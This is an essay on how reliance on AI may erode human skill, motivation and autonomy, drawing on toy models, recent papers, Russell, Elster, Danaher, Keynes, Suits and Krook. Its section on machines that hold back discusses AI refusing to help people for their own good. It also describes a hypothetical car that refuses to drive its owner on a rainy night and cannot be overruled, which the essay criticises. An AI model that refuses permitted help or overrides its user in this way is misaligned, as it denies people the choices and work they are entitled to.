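People can keep making an effort even when their income is secure or a machine does better. Swedish lottery winners kept going to work, and Go professionals studied harder after AlphaGo. People seem to keep trying as long as something they care about still depends on what they do. In Marienthal, children relied on their mothers to mend their clothes, while very little depended on what their fathers did. Go players' results depend on their own moves, and a biologist's hypothesis remains untested until someone runs the experiment.

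This also helps to explain why mathematicians disagree. Those who cared about being the first to prove something are no longer needed for that, or expect not to be soon, while those who wanted to understand the subject still have to do so themselves. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) want universities to hire people less for their papers and more for their talks, discussion and mentoring, which would reward understanding over being first. That would restore an incentive for mathematicians who seek understanding, but it would probably do little for someone with the motives of a young Lee Sedol.

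Money also matters. Poverty seems to have deepened the apathy in Marienthal, and fear of unemployment makes it hard for a graduate student to enjoy a long project. But the cases of people with secure incomes all come from societies where work was still available and worth doing, so they aren't evidence of whether people would stay active for decades on a good income if nothing depended on them.

A task can depend on a person without being useful. Chess is an invented task, yet millions of people work hard at it because they accept its rules, including the rule against help from machines. A power company could similarly hold a yearly black-start contest between control rooms, with the AI switched off and a prize for the fastest team. Engineers who like to win would practise for it, but those who care only about keeping the hospitals lit might not, because the AI would be doing that anyway.

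## How each loss causes the other, and which is harder to undo

An engineer who skips the yearly black-start contest misses a day's practice. By the next contest she is slower, the task looks harder, and she has less reason to enter. A small loss of either motivation or ability can start this cycle, which can continue after the original cause has gone.

### From will to skill and back

People who lose their drive or incentive to do something practise it less, and their skills fade. Losing skill can also reduce motivation, because people who are less likely to succeed have less reason to try and may lose confidence. *From Substitution to Scaffolding* (2026) describes a similar cycle among students, in which those who leave the thinking to AI overestimate what they have learnt and trust AI too much. They then feel less in charge of their work, believe less in their own ability and depend on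 AI more. One student remarked that when people are stressed, "it's easy for them to slip into casually using AI". Such remarks make the cycle plausible, but researchers would have to test the same students repeatedly to find out whether it happens.

Losing skill can also make people try harder. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) models a worker who adds effort to what her skill and an AI system contribute, until more effort is not worth it. Suppose she aims for a total of 10 units and her skill supplies 6, so she puts in 4 units of effort. If her skill drops to 3, she puts in 7, and the extra effort helps rebuild the skill. But if AI supplies the missing 3 units, she still puts in only 4, and her skill stays low.

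In a fuller version of the model, AI sometimes fails and skilled people are better at judging its output. Skilled people can then end up making more effort than unskilled people, and the population may split into a high-skill and a low-skill group.

### A small model of practice

The model below is only an illustration, with made-up numbers. An engineer has drive m and skill s, each between 0 and 1. She practises in any year when m + s is at least k, a bar that rises as AI improves, because she then gains less by doing the work herself. A high k represents a lost incentive, and a low m represents lost drive. Her skill changes once a year:

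- with practice, s becomes 0.8s + 0.2
- without practice, s becomes 0.8s

A year of practice closes a fifth of the gap between her skill and full skill, and a year of disuse removes a fifth of her skill. Her drive stays the same.

She starts with m = 0.5, s = 0.6 and k = 1.0. Her total is 1.1, which is above the bar k, so she practises. Then the bar rises to 1.2 for one year, perhaps because a company sells a very good AI system cheaply, before returning to 1.0.

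| Year | Bar (k) | Drive + skill | Does she practise? | Skill at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.10 | No | 0.48 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.98 | No | 0.38 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.88 | No | 0.31 |

In the second year she falls just short of the bar, so she doesn't resume, and each year of disuse takes her further below it. A brief loss of incentive has caused a lasting loss of skill, even though her drive never changed and the old incentive is back. A bonus that lowered the bar by 0.02 would have brought her back in the second year, but by the third year it would have to lower the bar by 0.12.

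The outcome depends heavily on when the cheap AI system arrives. If it had arrived one year later, her skill would have been 0.68, and she would have stopped for a year, dropped to 0.54 and then resumed. If it had arrived two years later, her skill would have been 0.74 and she would never have stopped.

We can use the same rules to compare an engineer who has lost her skill with one who has lost her drive, keeping the bar at 1.0 throughout.

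| | Drive | Skill now | Drive + skill | Skill after 1 year | Skill after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost skill | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.36 | 0.74 |
| Lost drive | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.26 |

The eager engineer practises and regains most of her skill. The indifferent one starts out far more skilled, but after five years she has little skill or motivation.

### What the result depends on

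This comparison is slightly unfair, because the two engineers start with different totals. If the indifferent engineer's skill were 0.9, her total would be 1.0 and she would keep practising. But with a drive of 0.1, she would stop if her skill fell any lower, while an engineer with a drive of 0.9 can recover from a skill as low as 0.1.

That difference comes from the assumption that practice changes skill while drive stays fixed. Research on intrinsic motivation suggests that success at a hard task might also increase drive. If it does, a little practice could restore both.

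The model also assumes that nobody makes her practise. An employer can require practice, even though it cannot make her want to do it. If the indifferent engineer's employer requires her to attend drills for four years, her skill rises from 0.80 to 0.92, her total reaches 1.02, and she continues practising after the requirement ends.

Another assumption is that people who rely on AI eventually lose all their skill. If their work with AI kept them at least half as skilled as a full expert, the first engineer's skill would drop only to 0.58 during her year off, and she would resume as soon as the bar came down.

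Finally, the model assumes that practice always works. Suppose the last expert has retired, leaving nobody to teach, so that each year skill becomes 0.8s whether or not people practise. The eager engineer with a drive of 0.9 and a skill of 0.2 now practises for four years while her skill sinks to 0.08, and in the fifth year she gives up. This scenario is too pessimistic, since a determined person can usually teach herself something, but it shows that a strong drive cannot restore a skill when practice has stopped working.

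### The same trap in larger models

Several published models use similar rules for how skill changes. In *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026), each task a person does without AI closes part of the gap between their current skill and full skill. A task done with AI closes much less of that gap, and repeated reliance on AI can reduce skill.

Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, models a population in which each person occasionally looks at someone else and is more likely to copy them if they are doing better. Unaided work at full skill is worth 1, and work with AI is worth b. A population of experts takes up AI only if b is above 1. Once everyone depends on AI, however, a person who goes back to working alone, whom Lambiotte calls a holdout, starts with almost no skill and may give up before relearning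 it. The population returns to unaided work only if each holdout wins over more than one AI user, on average, before giving up. In the main example, this requires b to fall below 0.32.

Between 0.32 and 1, a population stays as it started, whether expert or dependent. If people relearn twice as fast, the threshold for return rises from 0.32 to 0.49, so AI does not have to become as unattractive before people go back. The speed of forgetting affects how easily a population becomes dependent, but not this threshold. Training people who want to return may therefore do more to make return possible than slowing the loss of skill.

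Lambiotte also simulated a temporary advantage, such as a period of low prices. Assuming people reconsider their use of AI about once a week, an advantage lasting 15 weeks had no permanent effect in any simulation, while one lasting 17 weeks left the population dependent in all of them.

A model that gives everyone the average skill can make the trap look worse than it is. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) compares a model of that kind with one that follows individuals. In the averaged version, the population switches to AI when AI's benefit reaches about 0.93 and does not switch back until it falls to about 0.33. In the individual version, when skills adapt about as fast as people change their minds, the predicted thresholds are 0.96 and 0.79. People who still work alone keep their skill, so working alone remains worthwhile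 for them. But the population can then divide into experts and people who depend on AI. The trap disappears if people keep enough skill while they use AI.

Better AI makes the trap harder to avoid. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models a learner who hands more tasks to AI whenever it outperforms her. Let a be the AI system's skill on a scale from 0 to 1. At the rate of forgetting in the paper's main example, a learner who starts out as skilled as the system can reach full skill if she initially delegates less than (1 − a)/(1 + a) of her tasks. This limit is a third of her tasks when a is 0.5 and a ninth when a is 0.8.

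*Competitive and Complementary Tools* (2026) also finds two stable outcomes in a population, one where nearly everyone is competent and one where nearly everyone outsources. People in these models respond to results and costs. The models show how a lost incentive can become a lost capacity, but they can't be used to compare lost skill with lost drive because they don't include drive as a separate quantity.

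*The enrichment paradox* predicts a much harder recovery because it assumes that people need some skill in order to learn more. Under its formula, a person with no skill learns about 25 times more slowly than a person with half of full skill, whereas in the small model above, people with the least skill improve fastest. The paper concludes that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to recover. It acknowledges that current evidence supports its rates of decay but not its sudden thresholds or its two stable states, so the claim about centuries follows from its assumptions.

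### How people recover

People usually relearn a skill faster than they first learnt it. Hermann Ebbinghaus, who tested his own memory in the 1880s, found that he needed about a fifth less time to relearn lists of nonsense syllables after a month, even when he could recall little of them. *AI as Teammate* (2026), which discusses medical training, argues that deskilling is in principle the most straightforward of three harms to treat, because teachers can bring back the practice that AI displaced. They can also detect the loss, because the trainee used to do better.

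But syllables are much simpler to learn than a black start, and people who never learnt a skill have nothing to relearn. Frigerio and colleagues also note that relearning may get harder after long disuse in some fields.

Organisations can also recover lost skills, though doing so can be slow and expensive. In the 2000s the United States needed more of a material code-named Fogbank for its nuclear warheads, which it had last made in the 1980s. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that the responsible agency had kept few records of the process and that almost all the experts had left. Engineers took years to make it again, and eventually discovered that the original process had relied on an impurity that nobody had known was important. Like the eager engineer, the country had lost an ability but was still determined to get it back, and it had the money to do so.

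The best-known research on recovering the will to act began with dogs in the 1960s. Steven Maier and Martin Seligman found that dogs given electric shocks they could not stop often failed to escape later shocks, even when they only had to jump a low barrier. They called this learned helplessness. Calling the dogs or offering them food did little good, but after the researchers had dragged them over the barrier many times, the dogs began to jump by themselves. Compulsory practice also works for the indifferent engineer in the model when an incentive does not.

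In *Learned Helplessness at Fifty* (2016), Maier and Seligman reversed part of their explanation of why animals in their experiments became passive. They had thought that the animals learnt that nothing they did mattered. They later concluded from research on the brain that passivity is the default response to prolonged distress, and that animals have to learn that they have control. If something similar is true of people who depend on AI, taking the AI away would not be enough to restore their motivation. They would also need tasks in which they could see that their own actions made the difference.

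The comparison is loose because the dogs got shocks whatever they did, whereas AI users get good results without acting. The experiments show that animals can lose the readiness to act and regain it, but they are weak evidence of how long recovery would take after years of comfortable dependence.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts a loss of human agency as permanent only if people no longer have any realistic way to restore it. Extensive delegation alone does not prove that the loss is permanent. By this test, a society can recover a lost skill as long as someone can teach it and someone wants to learn. People who have lost motivation can recover it as long as others can still organise, require or pay for the practice. The greatest danger is losing both throughout a society, because everyone who could have taught others or organised practice would need the same help.

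### Stuart Russell's trillion years

Stuart Russell argues that this could happen because the will to learn depends on need. In the World Economic Forum's *Stuart Russell on AI's Future*, he says that people have put much of their civilisation into books, but "the books can't run it for us", so each generation has had to teach the next. He estimates that this has taken about a trillion person-years of teaching and learning, in an unbroken chain over tens of thousands of generations. That is eight or nine years for each of the 110 to 120 billion people demographers estimate have ever lived.

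AI is the first technology that might run civilisation without people who understand how civilisation works. Russell expects that people would then lose the incentive to learn this themselves or teach it to their children. On its own, this would be an ordinary loss of incentive, and people might start learning again if the need returned.

Russell goes further in the 80,000 Hours interview *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, saying that people did all this learning "because you have to" and that societies built a culture of grades, praise and Nobel prizes to reward it. He thinks this culture exists mostly because it is useful, though some people credit the Enlightenment. He says it might decay very rapidly once it has no use, unless people act to prevent this. He considers the resulting loss of purpose a disaster, and mentions it alongside nuclear war and climate change.

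In the small model, AI first raises k, and then the culture that produced people with a high m fades. Lowering k again would not restore m. A generation that grew up without that culture might have good reason to learn and still not care to, so a loss of incentive among parents could become a loss of drive among their children.

Russell supports this with the example of children raised by wolves, who do not write poetry or try to learn more about physics. He concludes that scientific curiosity is not natural but a product of thousands of years of culture. The example is weak evidence, because such children also grow up without language or human company. It suggests that curiosity about physics needs some culture, but not that it needs a culture built on necessity.

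Chess and Go are evidence against Russell's argument, since people still study both games hard although machines play them better. Customs can also outlast their original purpose. English schools made boys write Latin verse long after educated people had stopped needing Latin to communicate, but by then Latin had a new use, which was helping those boys get into universities and respected careers. Russell is probably right that rewards for learning need some support, but that support does not have to come from the need to keep civilisation going, and the decay may be slower than he fears.

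### Machines that hold back

Russell's remedy follows from his general proposal to build machines whose only purpose is to satisfy human preferences and which are uncertain what those preferences are. He told 80,000 Hours that people do not, in the long run, want to become enfeebled, so a well-designed machine would sometimes refuse to help. It would tell a person to tie their own shoelaces, as a parent eventually tells a child.

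Suppose the bar stays at 1.2 for the first engineer in the small model, whose skill has dropped to 0.48. If machines hold back enough help to lower the bar to 0.98 for three years, her skill rises to 0.73 and the sum of her drive and skill rises to 1.23. Machines can then offer full help again and she will keep practising, because her total is above 1.2. But if AI improves until the bar is 1.6, no amount of practice will be enough, because her drive and skill can never add up to more than 1.5. Machines would then have to hold back help permanently to keep her practising.

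Russell (2022) doubts that people would keep building such machines. He writes in *If We Succeed* that "exertion is tiring" and that short-sighted people may design AI systems to be "just a little more helpful than they would otherwise wish to be". He calls this a very slippery slope. Each step would seem harmless, because a single act of help, such as tying someone's shoelaces, does not make a person feeble.

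Another difficulty with the remedy is that people's preferences change with experience, so, as Russell notes, it is unclear whether a machine should serve a person's earlier or later wishes. A machine holds back because people want to stay capable. If they lose their drive, they may stop wanting this, and a machine that follows their new wishes would stop holding back. The remedy therefore works best before people lose their drive. Designers could make machines serve people's earlier wishes instead, but the machines would then overrule what people want now.

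Some people, like the chess players who wanted no tips in future training, would choose AI that gives less help, and employers may too. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) models a firm whose AI system outperforms a worker. Keeping the worker actively involved lowers output today, but it preserves a skill that the firm needs as a fallback and that the worker can use to get another job. Firms would therefore have some reason to pay for practice. That reason weakens as AI fails less often, and a firm may be reluctant to train people who can leave for a competitor. A regulator could require practice where failure would be very harmful, such as on a power grid.

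### Records, AI teachers and a few enthusiasts

Russell's chain may be harder to break than he suggests. Earlier societies could lose a skill completely when the last person who had it died, but today's societies would leave behind manuals, recordings and computer code. Although records cannot run a power grid, a determined learner can start from them, as the captain in *WALL-E* does with the ship's library.

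The Fogbank engineers found that records can leave out what matters most, sometimes because nobody knew that it mattered. People may also not realise that they need the records until they have no time to read them. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) argues that when AI does the work through which junior staff would have developed judgement, nobody notices that they lack it until a truly new problem arrives.

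Records can also go out of date. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) discusses a model by Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar in which people who work something out for themselves also add a little to what everyone knows. If AI gives them good personal advice, they make less effort and the common stock of knowledge shrinks. The paper objects that the model assumes AI cannot produce general knowledge, and that nobody has measured how sharply people would cut their effort. The first objection looks strong after the AI-generated proofs of 2026. But knowledge that AI adds helps people cope without AI only if some of them understand it.

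AI can help with that by teaching. With a good AI tutor, the eager engineer would no longer practise in vain after the last expert has retired. In one version of their model, Huang and Vishnoi let people learn from the AI system's work while they delegate. The low-skill outcome remained, but it was less severe. If people learn from AI as fast as they forget, they end up with half the AI system's skill instead of none.

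An AI teacher has to teach people before the AI fails. It can also make learning easier and more enjoyable without giving anyone a reason to start. AI teachers therefore do more to address Russell's worry that knowledge will stop being passed on than his worry about the culture that rewards learning.

A society may not need many learners, and people who love a skill will practise it whatever machines can do. In the small model, anyone with a drive of 1.0 practises even with no skill, if the bar stays at 1.0. Lambiotte's holdouts have a harder task because they must persuade everyone else. Even so, experts who never gave up have an advantage over people who return to unaided work after losing their skill. In one of Lambiotte's examples, a unit of skill held by someone who still works alone does about three times as much to bring the population back as the same skill held by an AI user.

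Enthusiasts choose what they enjoy, however, and that may not be what a society needs in an emergency. More people would probably volunteer to keep up chess than sewage treatment. Enthusiasts may also depend on skills that survive elsewhere. In 2008 a British charity completed *Tornado*, the first main-line steam locomotive built in the country since 1960, to a design from the 1940s. The charity had many of the original drawings, generous supporters and plenty of enthusiasm, but it still had to order the boiler from a German works that had never stopped building and repairing boilers.

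## When not wanting to is a harm and when it is freedom

Losing the desire to do something is not bad in itself. Most people have never wanted to build a steam locomotive, and nobody thinks less of them for it. A woman who no longer cares to do long division by hand has not lost much either. She has a calculator, and if she had a good reason to divide on paper, she would probably look up the method and do it. But she would lose something important if she stopped caring how her children were or whether her city was badly run.

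### If nobody regrets it

One answer is that losing the will to do something is bad only if the person would regret it. This leaves the judgement to the people concerned. By this test, the chess players who kept pressing the button against their own wishes were harmed, but the woman with the calculator is not. It also gives older people no grounds for calling a generation feeble just because it has different interests.

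People can stop regretting a loss for bad reasons. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster discusses Aesop's fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes, decides that they are sour and stops wanting them. If all that matters is whether the fox gets what he wants, he loses nothing when someone keeps the grapes from him. But he thinks they are sour only because he cannot have them. Elster calls this an adaptive preference, one that has changed, without the person noticing, to fit what is available.

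The economist Amartya Sen makes a similar point about poverty in *The Standard of Living* (1985), where he describes someone who is poor, overworked and ill, but whom religion or propaganda has made content. Sen thinks happiness is valuable but not the only thing that counts. He also considers desire a poor guide, because people without hope may have "the courage to desire little". He proposes looking instead at what people are able to do and be. To find out what they value, we would need to know what they would choose on "serious and fearless reflection".

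Dependence on AI differs from poverty because people who rely on AI still get the result. However, they may no longer be able to experience producing it themselves or being needed. A young mathematician who decides that proving theorems was always a childish ambition may have thought it over carefully, or may be dismissing the ambition because it now seems out of reach.

Regret is an especially poor guide to harm when people have lost the readiness to care. Someone who no longer cares much about anything is unlikely to care about that loss, so the worst cases might produce the fewest complaints. We could instead ask what she would have said beforehand if she had seen what she would become. But people who grew up with AI have no earlier view to compare, and earlier views can be wrong. A six-year-old might cry on hearing that she will one day lose all interest in her dolls, even though losing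 it won't harm her.

### Telling shrinking from maturing

Elster accepts that people can adjust their wants to their circumstances in a healthy way. An ageing footballer who realizes her playing career is over may deliberately redirect her ambition to coaching. Elster calls this character planning. It is hard to distinguish from sour grapes, because both begin with the belief that something is out of reach.

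Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, finds that none of several ways Elster tries to distinguish adaptive preferences from character planning works. Elster says that adaptive preferences form unconsciously, but so do hunger and the wish to sleep. He also suggests that in character planning, people's wants come to match what they want to want. Colburn answers with the philosopher Marilyn Friedman's example of a wife brought up to be obedient, who does not want to wash the dishes and wishes she did not feel that way. Her dislike of washing dishes is probably more her own than her wish to be rid of it.

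Colburn's own test is whether the true explanation of a preference has to stay hidden from the person who has it. Suppose a cinema flashes pictures of ice cream too briefly for anyone to notice, and the audience starts wanting some. They think they want it because ice cream is nice. Once they learn about the pictures, they must either find a reason of their own or treat the desire as an unwanted craving. Similarly, the fox cannot think "I believe these grapes are sour because I can't reach them" and go on believing they are sour.

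The woman who gave up long division passes this test easily. She can say that she stopped because a calculator does it for her, and still be content. But a student who calls programming dull might start to doubt his opinion if he realised that he began to find it dull just when he could no longer do it without AI.

Researchers could test this by finding people who have lost a skill and say it was not worth having, teaching a random half of them until they regain it, and then asking everyone how much they value it. If those who had relearnt the skill valued it much more than the others, some of the earlier indifference was probably sour grapes. The result would not be conclusive, because people also tend to value things more after working hard for them.

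Colburn's test detects only hidden influences, so it misses the programming students who used AI more than they thought was good for them, because they knew why they did it. It would also miss a man who said openly, "Machines do everything better than I do, so I've stopped trying." He isn't deceiving himself, and he has no regrets. To say that he has lost something, we need a reason, independent of his own opinion, to value effort or action.

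### From agents to recipients

In *The Rise of the Robots and the Crisis of Moral Patiency*, the legal philosopher John Danaher argues that robots and AI could reduce both people's ability and their willingness to act as moral agents. A moral agent understands moral reasons and takes responsibility for acting on them. A moral patient is someone others can help or wrong, such as a baby. Adults are normally both. Danaher thinks they will remain capable of agency but use it less, and will increasingly live as recipients of what machines provide. He compares agency to a muscle that weakens without exercise.

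He gives three reasons why this matters. In virtue ethics, living well consists partly in developing traits such as courage and honesty, and people develop them by acting. Liberal democracies give people rights largely because they can direct their own lives. And moral progress has often meant recognising the agency of women, slaves and others who had been denied it.

Danaher worries that people will lose several kinds of activity at once. Machines may take over most jobs, officials may approve recommendations they cannot explain, and apps may choose people's partners and manage their health. He does not mind people giving up a single activity, since someone who no longer has to drive may use the time to do more of something else. His argument therefore does not count against giving up long division, which leaves a person with plenty of other things to do.

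Whether people would give up so much is less certain. In *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence and the Crisis of Moral Passivity*, Chan objects that Danaher needs to support his assumption that most people will give in to the temptation to rely on AI too much. Danaher also says that a basic income would make people more like passive recipients, yet the Swedish lottery winners and the Americans who received $1,000 a month mostly kept working. Danaher concedes that many jobs are miserable and also restrict people's agency.

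Even if people did become more passive, Danaher's reasons give more support to the claim that people need the capacity and freedom to act than to the claim that they should act a great deal. The right to vote, for example, protects even citizens who don't use it. A pensioner who does little except grow tomatoes may be living well. If agency is good for people whatever they think of it, someone has to decide how much is enough, and a government that pushed people to strive for their own good would be overriding their agency in order to protect it. Danaher could reply that the pensioner is still an agent because she chose to grow tomatoes. That seems right, but it makes his warning less alarming, since people could go on making such choices in a highly automated world.

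### Striving for things nobody needs

Some writers think that people could keep striving once they no longer need to, and might be better off with less of the old kind of striving. The economist John Maynard Keynes predicted in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930) that living standards in advanced countries would be four to eight times higher within a century, and that humanity would then have solved its oldest problem, getting enough to live on. He looked forward to this with some dread, because "we have been trained too long to strive and not to enjoy". He thought that most rich people without duties or ties had already failed disastrously to use their leisure. He suggested sharing out the remaining work in three-hour shifts, or a fifteen-hour week, to satisfy people's old need to be busy.

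But Keynes also thought that much striving was a kind of illness. His "purposive" man always values the future results of an action above the action itself. In Keynes's example, the man does not love his cat but its kittens, and then only the kittens' kittens. If Keynes is right, a person who loses this sort of drive has recovered from an illness.

Incomes in Britain and the United States have since risen by about as much as Keynes expected, but most full-time employees still work more than twice the fifteen hours a week he predicted. He may have given part of the reason when he wrote that people's desire to be ahead of others might have no limit. People have so far kept striving as they have grown richer, and most have not learned to live without it.

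The philosopher Bernard Suits thought games could replace necessary work. *The Grasshopper* (Suits, 2014; first published in 1978) defines playing a game as "a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". *Bernard Suits' Utopia of Gameplay* (Yorke, 2019) sets out the full definition in four parts. Players pursue a goal they could describe without mentioning the game, they use only permitted means, the rules forbid some more efficient means, and the players accept these rules because they make the activity possible. In a 400-metre race, the goal is to cross a line and the permitted means is running round the track. The rules forbid cutting across the grass, and runners accept them because otherwise there would be no race.

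Suits thought work is worth doing mainly because it gives people leisure. If machines met every need, he thought, people would spend their lives playing games, and he considered this the ideal of existence.

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) considers how far the need for human effort might disappear. He distinguishes shallow redundancy, in which people have no jobs, from deep redundancy, in which nothing practical requires their effort. A person without a job still has to exercise to stay fit, but in a deeply redundant world, tiny machines in her body could keep her fit instead. Bostrom thinks a culture of leisure could deal with the loss of jobs fairly easily, and most of his book concerns the deeper problem. Calum Chace, who reviewed the book, doubts that such a world will ever exist, because solving one problem has always revealed several more.

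If Suits's utopia did exist, people would have no reason to jog for their health, but they could still run the 400 metres, since nobody ever needed them to go round the track. But many might find such a life too trivial. Research Outreach's *Envisioning Utopia* (2020) explains that Suits presents his ideas as a dialogue between Aesop's Grasshopper and two former ants, who would reject a life of nothing but games because they think work matters and games do not. To go on living, people like them might have to persuade themselves that their games were real work. Yorke objects that a society without practical needs would be so different from ours that we cannot imagine its games, so we have no good reason to believe playing them would be the best possible life.

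Games and other freely chosen goals also depend on the motivation that people may be losing. A person who has lost only the practical reasons for effort can take up chess or athletics, but someone who has lost the readiness to start and persist is no more likely to take on an unnecessary obstacle than a necessary one. Forcing him to play would not satisfy Suits's definition, because the attempt has to be voluntary.

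### Does deferring to better decisions end autonomy?

People might play games with great energy while an AI system made all the important decisions about their lives. Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, thinks this would be a disaster even if the system always acted in their interests. Krook defines autonomy as the capacity to determine the course of one's own life, from one's own motives and without outside control. The paper argues that once AI makes better decisions than people do, they can either decide for themselves and get worse results, or obey and live "as something of a slave".

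He compares obedience to conservatorship, in which a court gives a guardian power over someone's money and personal life. The singer Britney Spears lived under one from 2008 to 2021, while she recorded and toured. In 2021 she told a judge that she wanted her life back. He also notes that defenders of American slavery claimed slaves were happy. He argues that no reward can make up for a loss of autonomy.

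These comparisons leave out an important difference. Someone who takes a doctor's advice can ignore it tomorrow or find another doctor, but slaves could not dismiss their owners, and Spears could not dismiss her father, who was her conservator. She was disempowered because the law stopped her from running her life, though she was able and willing to.

What people hand over also matters. Colburn describes autonomy as deciding for oneself what is valuable and then living by that decision. A woman who values seeing her friends and lets a self-driving car take her to them has handed over only the driving. Krook cites insurance data in which such cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers, so letting the car drive may be an excellent decision. He then imagines a car that refuses to take its owner to her best friend's birthday party because the night is rainy. She can no longer decide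 whether friendship matters more than safety, because she cannot overrule the car. If it had warned her about the roads and then driven her there, she would have kept her autonomy.

Krook's argument also has an internal difficulty. He says that it will become illogical for people to make their own decisions, because the results will be worse. But if no reward can make up for lost autonomy, it would be logical to accept worse results to keep it. He could reply, in an argument much like Russell's slippery slope, that people lose very little autonomy with each decision they hand over, so they sensibly hand over one after another and end up with almost none.

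People can defer to better decisions and remain autonomous as long as they can take those decisions back. They lose their autonomy when the system prevents this, when they can no longer judge its advice, or when they no longer care to take decisions back. Krook's discussion of deskilling describes how people might lose the ability to judge, but he says less about those who could still judge and do not bother.

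### Two cities with an AI administrator

This difference matters most in politics, where one person's indifference affects other people. Suppose two cities have each put an AI administrator in charge of housing, benefits and water, and citizens can overrule any of its decisions by a vote. In the first city, people understand the system well enough to spot its mistakes but never check its decisions or vote. In the second, people attend every meeting and vote constantly, but they no longer understand how the system works or what a good decision looks like. Danaher says that an official who is "not inclined or able" to question an algorithm is little more than a rubber stamp, and the same could be said of the citizens in both cities.

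In ordinary times, the indifferent city does better. Suppose each administrator makes 1,000 decisions a year and gets 95% of them right. The indifferent city lives with 50 mistakes. The eager city overrules 100 decisions, but its people cannot tell good ones from bad, so about 95 of those they overrule were right. Even if they correct the other 5, the city ends the year with 140 mistakes.

In a third city, people who understood the system and checked 100 decisions at random would find about 5 mistakes and miss about 45. That is a lot of work to find so few mistakes, which helps to explain why sensible people might stop checking.

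Now suppose a faulty update makes each administrator wrong half the time. The city that understands and checks would find about 50 mistakes in its first 100 decisions and know that something was badly wrong. The indifferent city could find this out just as easily, but nobody there checks. The eager city overrules 100 decisions as usual, spoiling about 50 good ones and correcting at most 50 bad ones. At best, it ends the year with about 500 mistakes, the same as if it had overruled nothing.

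What happens next depends on whether the indifferent citizens lack only an incentive or have lost their drive.

| Emergency | Able, but had no incentive | Able, but without drive | Eager, but without understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| A faulty update causes hundreds of wrong decisions | Act once the harm is obvious, and find the fault | See the harm and may leave it | See the harm and protest, but cannot find the fault |
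| The administrator stops in midwinter | Can restore the water within days | May wait for someone to give orders | Can share food and shelter, but need outsiders to restore the water |
| The city has five years to replace the administrator | Can do it, if the deadline seems real | Probably lose their skills as well | Can learn, if they find teachers |

The eager city is better off than it seemed in the first calculation, because people can judge results they cannot explain. Voters who know little about monetary policy still notice rising prices. If hundreds of families lose their homes by mistake, eager citizens will demand that the city bring back last year's version of the software or call in experts from elsewhere. They may manage well in a crisis that develops over months, but they may run out of time if the water supply fails, because a city cannot go without water for long.

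The indifferent city's advantage is also unlikely to last, because people who never check decisions get no practice. After ten or twenty years, its citizens may be neither able nor willing to check them.

Self-government has arguably never needed a whole population of capable, attentive citizens. Most voters today could not audit a city's accounts, and many do not vote, but auditors, journalists and opposition parties watch the government for them. Similarly, a few hundred people who understood the AI administrator and cared about its mistakes might protect a city of a million. Relying on such auditors is probably the best practical answer for both cities, but it has two weaknesses. The auditors would gain a great deal of power, because few other people could check their work, and they would need a public willing to act on what they found. The eager city has such a public and could hire auditors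 from outside. The indifferent city already has people who could do the job, but enough residents would have to vote to pay for it.
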